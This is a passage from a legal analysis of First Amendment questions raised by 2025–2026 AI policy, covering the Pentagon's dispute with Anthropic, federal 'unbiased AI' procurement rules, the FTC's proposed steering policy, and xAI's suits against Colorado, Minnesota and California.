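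*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) starts from *303 Creative*, the wedding website case. Like the designer in that case, Anthropic's employees decide what their product should express, since they write down the values they want Claude to have and train the model to follow them. Özden treats *303 Creative* as law that courts have to apply, without endorsing the result.

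The D.C. Circuit received fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic, including briefs from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many focused on issues other than whether safeguards are speech. In California, for instance, trade associations described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and 38 people who work on AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

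Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The think tank generally holds that a state may restrict a digital product in any way it could restrict a physical one, which would leave little room for a compelled speech claim. The Justice Department told Lin that no speech or expressive conduct was at issue. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company".

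The First Amendment analysis depends heavily on which safeguard the government wants removed. The Department formally demanded changes to usage restrictions. Striking a sentence from a contract changes what the customer may do, but it doesn't make Claude say anything new, so FIRE's brief seems to overstate the demand when it describes an attempt to change Claude's output. A ban on autonomous weapons is also mostly about conduct. When a model identifies a target and fires without human involvement, no one reads its output and decides whether to agree, so the closest precedent is *Vartuli*, the case about automated trading signals. The surveillance restriction is a little closer to speech, since a model that reviews Americans' messages may write reports for an analyst to read.

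An order to retrain Claude would raise a much more serious compelled speech question. Suppose the Department required Anthropic to delete the passages on privacy from Claude's constitution and train a new version that never raised concerns about surveillance. Anthropic's employees would have to write different principles, and the model's answers would change. Özden has a similar case in mind. The government could argue that it was ordering a custom tool for its own staff, and that no analyst would mistake the tool's reports for Anthropic's opinions. *303 Creative* weakens the first argument, because the designer's websites were custom work too.

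Whether the government is buying or commanding also matters. A developer that dislikes a proposed contract can turn it down and lose only the sale, which is a much smaller burden on speech than a legal order. If the government used the Defense Production Act to require retraining, the developer would have to comply or break the law, and the government could no longer argue that it was merely a customer choosing a product.

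Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has ruled on it. If he had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude and a court had applied strict scrutiny, he would have had to show that no less restrictive option was available. That would have been difficult because he told Amodei at the February meeting that the Department had many other vendors.

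## Federal rules on truthful and neutral models

While the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions, other federal agencies were writing AI contracts that required models to answer truthfully and take no political side. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), issued in July 2025, required agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed treating hidden slanting of a model's answers as deception, whoever the customer is. The FTC's proposal is more vulnerable under the First Amendment, which gives government much more freedom when it buys than when it regulates.

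### What the purchasing order requires

The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily see them.

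DEI is the only ideology the order names. Trump's list of DEI concepts includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, and his examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. A law that punished private speakers on these terms would almost certainly be viewpoint discrimination. But an agency that puts a chatbot on its website is choosing how to address the public, and a government may choose its own message.

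In December 2025 the White House budget director explained how agencies should apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told them to request at least four things from every vendor:

- the policy on acceptable uses of the model;
- a summary of its training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

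An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules, which would include a state's. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. His guidance does not apply to national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

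Agencies are supposed to make these terms material to payment, and a vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Materiality also matters under the False Claims Act, which can make a contractor pay triple damages for knowingly false claims, so a careless promise of neutrality could be expensive. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, however, criticizes the guidance as too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little about existing contracts.

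### How the contract clause changed

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further in a draft contract clause in March 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), repeated both principles but left out the exception for judgments that users request or can see. It also barred an AI system from refusing a government request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require vendors to retrain their models. Hegseth had cut off Anthropic over a similar demand a week earlier.

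In its June draft of the clause, GSA removed the reference to DEI. It also replaced a license to use the model for any lawful government purpose with one limited to the work in the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But the draft would have barred contractors from embedding ideological judgments through training data or fine-tuning (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to it (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

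GSA issued a much milder version at the end of September (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology | No "dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No "ideological dogmas", and no embedding of ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
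| Cost of removing the model after termination | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Capped, and only after written notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most of the neutrality language (Will, 2026, in *‘Hallelujah’*). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask how the vendor tests for compliance with the principles. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but worries that "ideological" could become code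 for whatever content officials decide to reject.

### What a buyer may demand

No one has a right to a federal contract, but the government may not impose an unconstitutional condition by offering one on terms that make a company give up its freedom of speech. This rule is hard to apply to AI because a contract for a chatbot has to include some terms about what the chatbot should do. Two Supreme Court cases about grants show roughly where the limit is.

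In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the government funded family planning clinics but barred the funded projects from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Doctors and clinics argued that the government was paying them to stay silent. The Court ruled 5–4 for the government, reasoning that it had chosen to fund one kind of service and could require that its money be spent on that service. A clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program with separate funds.

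*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) reached the opposite result. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worked with sex workers and feared losing their trust. The Court ruled 6–2 for the groups, saying that the government may set conditions that define what its program pays for, but may not use the funding to control what recipients say outside the program. The required policy affected everything a group did, because an organization can't hold one opinion while it spends federal money and the opposite opinion the rest of the time.

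If the Agriculture Department buys a chatbot for farmers, it can therefore require that chatbot to answer questions about crop insurance without volunteering opinions on immigration. It could not make the developer's public chatbot follow the same rule, or make the company declare that it opposes DEI. The developer's freedom to refuse the contract would not make those terms constitutional, since the groups in *Alliance for Open Society* could also have refused the money.

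A vague word like "ideological" is less of a problem in a government purchase than in a criminal law. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld a law requiring the agency to consider "general standards of decency" when it awarded grants to artists. The Court thought imprecise criteria were tolerable when the government acts as a patron, but warned that the case would be different if officials used those criteria to penalize disfavored viewpoints. A developer would rely on that warning if it lost a contract because its model mentioned systemic racism, while a rival whose model had the opposite slant kept its contract. If officials instead dropped a contractor because of its executives' public criticism, a court would probably apply the *Pickering* test.

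### One model for every customer

*Rust* depended on the clinics' ability to keep the funded project separate from their other work. A developer that sells one model to the Agriculture Department, a newspaper and a high school student may have no such separation. If it retrains the model to satisfy the department, the answers the newspaper and the student get will change too.

The government would reply that this is the developer's own business decision. If a city buys only electric buses, a manufacturer may find it cheaper to make all its buses electric, but the city has not regulated the buses other customers buy. The purchasing order applies only to models the government buys, and Trump wrote in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

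The developer's best precedent is *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984). Congress had barred public broadcasting stations that took federal grants from airing editorials. A station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not broadcast an editorial even with private money, because it had no way to separate its federally funded activities from the rest. The Court struck down the ban 5–4 and suggested that the result might be different if stations could editorialize through separate affiliates. A developer with one set of weights could argue that it, too, has no way to separate its federal work from the rest. It could add that Trump began the order by discussing how Americans "of all ages" will learn from AI, a concern that goes well beyond what agencies need from their software.

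The precedent fits closely only if the developer can't comply without changing the shared model. The order lets vendors satisfy the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing system instructions, specifications or test results, which doesn't change the answers other customers get. A developer can also write system instructions that apply only to the department. Either method limits the effect to the contract, as in *Rust*. The effect of the June draft's ban on embedding judgments through training data would have been harder to limit this way, because training data determines the weights that every customer uses. That draft was probably the version of the policy most vulnerable to challenge.

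The issued clause still calls for contractors to use reasonable efforts when they "design, train, and configure" a model, but only to make its factual answers accurate and objective. A developer would struggle to show that this changes its message. The tests for ideological content are a greater risk. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the clause leaves "a little bit of room" for officials to coerce a vendor. Because the government can suspend a model at any time, a developer might tone down the version it sells to everyone to avoid trouble.

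### The FTC's theory of steering

The second policy began as a challenge to state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FTC to address state laws that require developers to alter the "truthful outputs" of their models. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration needed an argument that such laws conflict with a federal statute.

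The FTC offered one on July 1, 2026, in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statute is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices. The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies promise accuracy, both in advertisements and in what they tell users directly, and users rely on this.
2. A company steers its system if it intentionally makes the system pursue a goal other than the one the user set or would reasonably expect.
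3. A user who doesn't know about the other goal takes the answer for the system's best attempt at accuracy, and so is misled.
4. The company's reason is no excuse. It may be obeying a state law, responding to public pressure or promoting its own politics.
5. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides it.

Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists the FTC's examples of steering: adjusting factual answers to fit an ideology, building in "equity" goals, and avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. The agency's main target among state laws is Colorado's revised AI act, which it interprets as pushing developers to avoid output that could have discriminatory effects.

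The FTC attributes hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, to limited technology and resources, so it does not consider them deceptive by themselves (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, 2026). A company could lawfully steer its model, but it would have to disclose repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously that the system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request or expect (Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, 2026).

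The option of disclosure weakens the fifth step. The FTC is right that a state can't require a company to deceive its customers. But if a developer can cure the deception by telling users what it has done, it can obey both the state law and Section 5, unless the state also forbids the disclosure. A court would want a better reason than such an avoidable conflict to hold that federal law preempts the state's.

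The fourth step could work against officials who pressure developers. If OpenAI had quietly moved Trump up ChatGPT's ranking of presidents to placate Missouri's attorney general, it would have steered its model in response to political pressure. So would a developer that secretly slanted its public chatbot to please federal buyers. The theory could therefore discourage some jawboning, if the FTC were willing to apply it to changes the administration likes.

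### The comments and the proposal's status

Critics of the proposal agreed with parts of it. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, agreed that a company's motive is irrelevant to whether it has deceived anyone, and that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service is inadequate. The Cato Institute thought the FTC was right to draw attention to the free speech problems of state AI laws, but urged the agency to be restrained about its own authority.

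Other groups wanted the FTC to drop the proposal altogether. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) filed a joint comment. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil and human rights organizations also called for withdrawal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputed the proposal's factual premise, accusing the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate.

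That criticism is strongest for decisions about people. A bank's model might underestimate how reliably some applicants repay loans because it was trained on data from years of discriminatory lending. Correcting the error would make the model both fairer and more accurate. But fairness and accuracy can also conflict, as they did when Google's image generator produced images of Black Nazis, and the FTC has a fair point about cases like that.

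The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC 2026), and the comment period closed on July 31. The agency does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final statement would not bind anyone. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls policy statements the least binding form of agency guidance and describes as curious the FTC's decision to ask for comments on one. The FTC would still have to prove that a particular company had violated Section 5. But a developer that depends on regulators' goodwill may change its model without waiting for a case.

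### Product claims and political judgments

The government can clearly punish false claims about a product, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. The FTC sued the security company Evolv in 2024 over its claims about how well its AI scanners detect weapons. If a developer advertised a chatbot as having "no political agenda" but secretly instructed it to play down one party's scandals, the FTC could bring a similar case. It could rely on the advertisement and the instructions without deciding which party's scandals were worse.

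The theory is much weaker when there is no such advertisement and the FTC must rely on what users supposedly expect. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the agency has not identified a consumer who was deceived. The title refers to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit advertisements for sugary food on children's television, which ended when Congress cut back the agency's powers.

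Models also have no neutral version against which to measure steering. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC has misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. Before developers train a model to behave in particular ways, it imitates the text it was trained on, which includes both encyclopedias and conspiracy theories. Training it to answer more like the encyclopedias is steering in the ordinary sense of the word, and most users welcome it.

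This hardly matters for many factual questions, because everyone agrees on the answer. But suppose a user asks why the police stop Black drivers more often than white drivers in some city. One developer has trained its model to begin with evidence of discrimination, and another has trained its own to begin with differences in where police patrol. Each may sincerely believe its approach is more accurate. If the FTC calls the first answer ideological and the second neutral, it has taken a side in the dispute.

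An agency that did this would be regulating by viewpoint. If a court treated the developer's choices as editorial, *Moody* would be a serious obstacle, since it bars government from rebalancing private speech. The FTC's reference to "equity" goals makes this risk more plausible, especially since the President has already classed unconscious bias and systemic racism as parts of a destructive ideology. The proposal could be enforced evenly, but a developer could reasonably doubt that it would be.

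The agency's best reply is that it would not have to judge anyone's opinions. A developer could build a progressive or conservative chatbot, or one that refused to discuss politics, as long as it told users. The FTC has long treated undisclosed influence as deceptive without deciding what the answer should have been without it. In 2002, for example, its staff told search engines to label results that advertisers had paid for. The staff didn't need to know which hotel, for instance, was best, because the payment was a fact users would want to know, and a hidden political instruction is also a fact about the product.

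This is a good reply when the evidence comes from the company itself. If internal messages showed that a developer believed one answer was correct and trained its model to give another, the FTC could prove deception by the company's own standard. A policy limited to such cases and to false advertising would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

It works less well when the developer believes its model is accurate and the FTC disagrees. The company would then have to announce that it puts some other goal ahead of accuracy, which it denies. Courts apply lenient *Zauderer* review only to required disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial. "Our system instructions tell the model not to endorse candidates" would qualify, but "Our model favors equity over truth" would not, because the company and the FTC disagree about whether it is true.

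### Could safety training count as steering?

The FTC's definition is broad enough to raise this question about almost any model. For instance, developers intentionally train models to withhold instructions for making nerve gas, even when a user asks for them and an accurate answer exists. This puts the developer's goal ahead of the user's request.

An open refusal should still be safe under the theory because it doesn't mislead users, who can see that the model has declined and can look elsewhere. Most people also expect a commercial chatbot to have limits, and Section 5 protects the expectations of reasonable consumers. A developer could argue on the same basis that giving a suicidal user a crisis line isn't deceptive, even if the user had asked about a drug dose.

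Hidden safety measures are harder to defend. Suppose a developer worries about biological weapons and trains its model to answer some questions about viruses vaguely or incompletely, without saying that anything is missing. A legitimate researcher might take such an answer as complete and waste months relying on it. This closely fits the FTC's theory, even though the developer's motive was good. The developer could avoid the problem by having the model say that it won't go into detail, though in rare cases this might reveal to a would-be attacker which details matter.

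Avoiding political topics is the most uncertain case because the FTC gives it as an example. A reply stating that the model doesn't endorse candidates tells the user enough, while quietly changing the subject does not, and developers may be unsure how much explanation the agency wants. Publishing a training constitution would help show that a developer was not hiding its aims, but it might not be enough, since few users read such documents and the FTC wants repeated, conspicuous disclosures. A short notice in the conversation when the model is holding something back would be more useful to users than a general warning on every screen.

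The government's own purchasing terms support a narrow reading. Will reports that the clause GSA issued gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Federal buyers therefore treat guardrails as part of what they are paying for, so the FTC would have difficulty arguing that ordinary customers expect a model without any.

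## State laws on what a model may produce: Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's AI act, the FTC's main target among state laws, began in 2024 as SB 24-205. The legislature wanted to stop AI systems from discriminating when they help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a law banning tools that make realistic images of real people's intimate body parts. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued over both laws on First Amendment grounds. It needs different arguments against each because Colorado's law was mainly about decisions, while Minnesota's is about images.

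### What Colorado required

SB 24-205 covered "high-risk" systems, which made or were a substantial factor in making consequential decisions about people, such as those on hiring, lending, housing, insurance, health care and school admissions. Their developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavored people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Businesses that used the systems, which the law called deployers, had a similar duty.

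The word "impact" meant that a system could break the rule without anyone intending it to. For instance, a hiring model that marks down applicants with gaps in their work history may reject more women than men.

The law also required developers to give deployers a summary of the training data, an account of how they had tested the system, and a description of its known limits and risks of discrimination. Developers had to publish a statement on how they managed those risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination. Deployers had to assess each system's impact and inform people when it contributed to a decision against them. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.

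### xAI's complaint

On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. xAI wrote in its complaint that it had designed Grok to answer to "only evidence and reason", and that Colorado wanted to make Grok promote the state's "ideological views on various matters, racial justice in particular". It accused the state of requiring developers to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). According to Baker Botts, xAI expected to have to change Grok's training, system instructions and outputs.

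According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI's complaint argued that the law compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened users' speech. xAI also argued that key provisions were too vague, that Colorado was regulating business in other states, and that the law denied equal protection.

The best support for the viewpoint argument is an exception in SB 24-205. The law did not count it as discrimination to use a system to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so Colorado had taken a side in a political dispute over when a company may consider race. But the exception was about whom a company recruits. Every anti-discrimination law has to define discrimination, and a legislature can do that without telling anyone what to say about it.

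### The Justice Department's narrower claim

On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was moving to join the case on xAI's side. The court allowed the intervention, which was the department's first in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

In its announcement, the department mentions only the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, although the suit it joined included a speech claim. It objects that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and exempted some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the department's complaint in the same way. One of the department's officials also said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias",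 which could be read as a speech objection.

The equal protection argument doesn't depend on whether a model's output is speech. The worry is that a company liable for unequal results will start treating job applicants differently by race to even out those results. Because this complaint is about who gets the job, it assumes that SB 24-205 regulated decisions, which is closer to Colorado's description of the law than to xAI's.

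### The pause and the replacement

Colorado and xAI agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI law, and on April 27 Judge Cyrus Chung barred the state from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026). Chung did not find anything wrong with the law.

On May 14, before SB 24-205 could take effect, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it. No court has ruled on xAI's speech claim. Federal courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so to continue its suit xAI would have to show that the new act also burdens its speech. The argument could well come up again, because the FTC has made a similar objection to the new act.

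### One model, two uses

An employer might use Grok to score job applicants from 0 to 100 and interview only those above 70. Colorado would have had a strong defense against a First Amendment claim here, because courts usually treat antidiscrimination laws as regulating conduct. In *FAIR*, the military recruiting case, the Supreme Court noted that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring does not become a law about speech just because it may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

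xAI could object that it is not the employer. The Court dealt with a similar intermediary in *Pittsburgh Press v. Human Relations Commission* (1973), in which it let a city forbid a newspaper to sort help-wanted advertisements into columns for men and women. The columns helped employers discriminate illegally, and the newspaper's choice of layout did not protect it. A score that an employer applies automatically has an even weaker claim to protection, since it resembles the trading signals in *Vartuli* that customers followed without thinking.

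Suppose instead that someone asks Grok whether universities should consider race in admissions, and Colorado's attorney general thinks the answer ignores the history of segregation. If the attorney general sued to make xAI change the answer, *303 Creative*, the wedding website case, would favor the company, because the Colorado law in that case was also a general ban on discrimination. xAI would first have to show that Grok's answers are protected speech. The company's statement that it designed Grok to disregard "political correctness" would help, because it describes a deliberate choice about how the model should treat political subjects.

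SB 24-205 probably did not cover this second use, since answering a question about admissions policy doesn't decide whether anyone gets into a university. The law also excluded from the high-risk category any chatbot that only provides information and answers questions, if it had a usage policy prohibiting "discriminatory or harmful" content. xAI could fairly object to that condition, which gave developers a reason to adopt a speech policy the state preferred. But the condition may have had little effect, because a chatbot that played no part in consequential decisions already fell outside the main definition of high-risk.

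This would have been a serious problem for a facial challenge. Under *Moody*, a court would have had to consider all the law's applications, most of which involved hiring, lending and similar decisions. xAI would have had a much better case if it had waited for the state to demand a different answer from Grok and then challenged that demand.

Some uses are harder to classify, such as when a manager asks a chatbot which of two finalists to hire and gets three paragraphs of advice. The manager is free to ignore the written advice, but it may still be a substantial factor in the decision. A state would have a stronger position under the First Amendment if it could prove discrimination by comparing who was hired with who applied. If it has to argue that the advice reflects the wrong attitude toward race, it is regulating what the chatbot says.

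The two uses can also be connected, because retraining Grok to make its scores fairer may change its answers about admissions. The developer could usually avoid this by correcting the scores in the hiring product or by forbidding customers to screen applicants with the model. If retraining were the only solution, xAI's claim that a rule about hiring had changed its speech would be much more convincing.

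### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota did not have to define bias. Its law, published as the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software. They may not let a user "nudify" an image or video, do it on a user's behalf, or advertise a service that does it. To nudify a picture is to alter or generate it so that:

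- it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show; and
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person.

The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so someone skilled in Photoshop may still make the same picture by hand. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. People in the pictures can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages.

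Legislators had plenty of evidence of harm, and the bill passed with only one vote against it. Three women testified that a man they trusted had made pornographic images of them and dozens of others. An advocacy group for victims of sexual violence cited an estimate that a new image tool on a social media site had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 of children. The tool was Grok, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

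### Lawful images that the ban may cover

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It agrees that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images without consent. Its main argument is overbreadth, a ground for striking down a law that restricts too much protected speech along with the speech it may lawfully restrict. The protected applications have to be substantial in comparison with the legitimate ones. Overbreadth also lets a challenger raise other people's rights, because people who are afraid of a broad law may stay silent instead of suing.

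Fortune (2026) reported that xAI objected to the law's lack of an exception for people who consent to an image or make one of themselves. xAI also complained that the law covers body parts people routinely show in public. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* explains that the law's definition includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI's examples of images the law might ban include shirtless men and a picture of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers.

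The state answered in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Reading that brief alongside the statute gives roughly the following results for pictures that a user makes with an automatic tool:

| Picture | Does the law ban it? | Is it protected speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse imagery of a real child | Yes | No |
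| Realistic nude image of a coworker who never agreed to it | Yes | Disputed, but a narrow ban would probably survive |
| An adult's nude image of herself, made from her own photo | Yes | Probably |
| A fully clothed man, altered to show him in a Speedo | Yes, according to the state | Usually |
| Realistic satire of a shirtless politician | Disputed | Yes |
| A restored family photo or a coloring page | No | Yes |

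The state's case is clearest for child sexual abuse imagery. The law covers only identifiable people, so it largely avoids the problem of images that depict no actual child. The state's claim to the court that nonconsensual sexual images of adults are "constitutionally unprotected too" is less convincing. It relies on *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against spreading private sexual images. But that court applied strict scrutiny, which would have been unnecessary if the images had no protection.

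The state's treatment of satire is confusing. In its brief, the state first says that a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman is acceptable as long as it isn't made with an automatic tool. It then says that the law "fully exempts parody and satire", because no reasonable person would take a parody for fact. If the second statement is right, the first is unnecessary. A developer that could owe $500,000 would probably assume that the exemption doesn't apply and block the picture.

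Minnesota has a good argument that xAI's few examples of harmless uses are a weak basis for the comparison *Moody* requires between a law's constitutional and unconstitutional applications. Several of the examples, such as coloring pages, are not covered by the law. xAI reported that it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts in 2026 and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it gave no comparable figures for lawful images that the ban would block.

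### Is the ban about a tool or about pictures?

Minnesota's more ambitious argument is that an image generator is a tool, so banning one of its features regulates conduct. The state cites *Corley*, which concerned the DVD-decryption program DeCSS, and the Third Circuit's ruling on gun files. But DeCSS unlocked a DVD whatever the movie was about, while Minnesota's law applies to a picture only because of what it shows. That makes the law look content-based, and a court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny. The exemption for skilled users supports the state's claim that it is targeting a tool, but it also makes the law harder to defend under strict scrutiny, because a convincing fake humiliates its victim however it was made. The state's best explanation for the exemption is scale, since automatic tools let people with no skill make these pictures in seconds.

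The state also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. In its complaint, xAI calls the results "images and videos that users create", but it told a court in Colorado that Grok's outputs were its own speech. These positions seem inconsistent, but they can be reconciled because Grok gets much less direction from a user when it writes an essay on racial justice than when it edits a photograph. Even so, xAI has to rely mostly on its users' rights in Minnesota, as Character Technologies did in *Garcia*.

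Minnesota says xAI can't represent those users because the company forbids them to nudify real people and has sued at least one for evading its filters. That fairly describes xAI's relationship with people who make abusive images, but the users whose rights matter for overbreadth are those who want something like a political joke or a picture of themselves in swimming trunks. xAI has an obvious commercial interest in serving them.

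xAI's complaint about strict liability is also a serious one. The law requires no proof that a company knew what its tool was producing, so a developer with good filters is liable if a user gets around them. Like the bookseller in *Smith v. California*, a developer might respond with too much caution, for example by refusing to edit any photograph of a person. Minnesota replies that xAI clearly knows how to detect misuse and admits that it can disable the feature selectively.

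### The rulings so far

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law before it took effect, and on September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for a later ruling, so he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). The Justice Department had filed in support of xAI in this case too, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

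xAI appealed. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while it considers the appeal, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts normally consider an applicant's chances of winning before they grant such a request, so the order is an encouraging sign for xAI. But the judges may have disagreed with Frank only about the delay or the harm. The state has also asked Frank to dismiss the case, which would require him to consider the speech claim.

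### How a legislature could draft better laws

Minnesota could remove most of the overbreadth problem by limiting the law to nudity and sexual images, exempting images of consenting adults, and protecting companies that take reasonable precautions. An app can't easily verify that the person in a photograph agreed, and a company could claim that its weak filters were reasonable. But the law would still cover nearly all the abuse that the three women described, and it would be much easier to defend under strict scrutiny.

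A law on discriminatory decisions can be broader. Colorado's duty covered many industries and protected traits, but this breadth did not by itself threaten speech, because the state could enforce the duty by looking at who got jobs and loans. The safest version of such a law would not cover a model's general answers or require the developer to adopt any policy on harmful content. Vagueness would still be a problem, since a developer needs to know what counts as reasonable care.

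Making a law about bias in a model's answers more precise would not resolve its First Amendment problem. If a state replaced a general duty to avoid racial bias with a rule that chatbots must acknowledge systemic racism, developers would know exactly what to do and the rule would affect far fewer answers. But it would plainly be viewpoint discrimination, as would a rule that chatbots must deny systemic racism.

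## xAI v. Bonta: forced disclosure about training data

California has regulated AI models more lightly than Colorado or Minnesota. Its AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model but does not regulate the model's answers. On December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The company argues that the requirement compels speech and must survive strict scrutiny.

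### What developers have to publish

The law covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially updated them since January 1, 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the 12 topics each summary has to cover. Most call for plain facts, such as "the sources or owners of the datasets", the number of data points (a range is enough), and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material. Two also call for reasons, since the developer has to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and, if it cleaned or modified the data, give "the intended purpose of those efforts".

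The statute doesn't specify how detailed this "high-level summary" must be, and developers have kept theirs short. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's summary names broad sources such as public material, data from partners, and information from users. xAI has posted a similarly general summary, so an illustrator can't learn from it whether Grok trained on a particular drawing.

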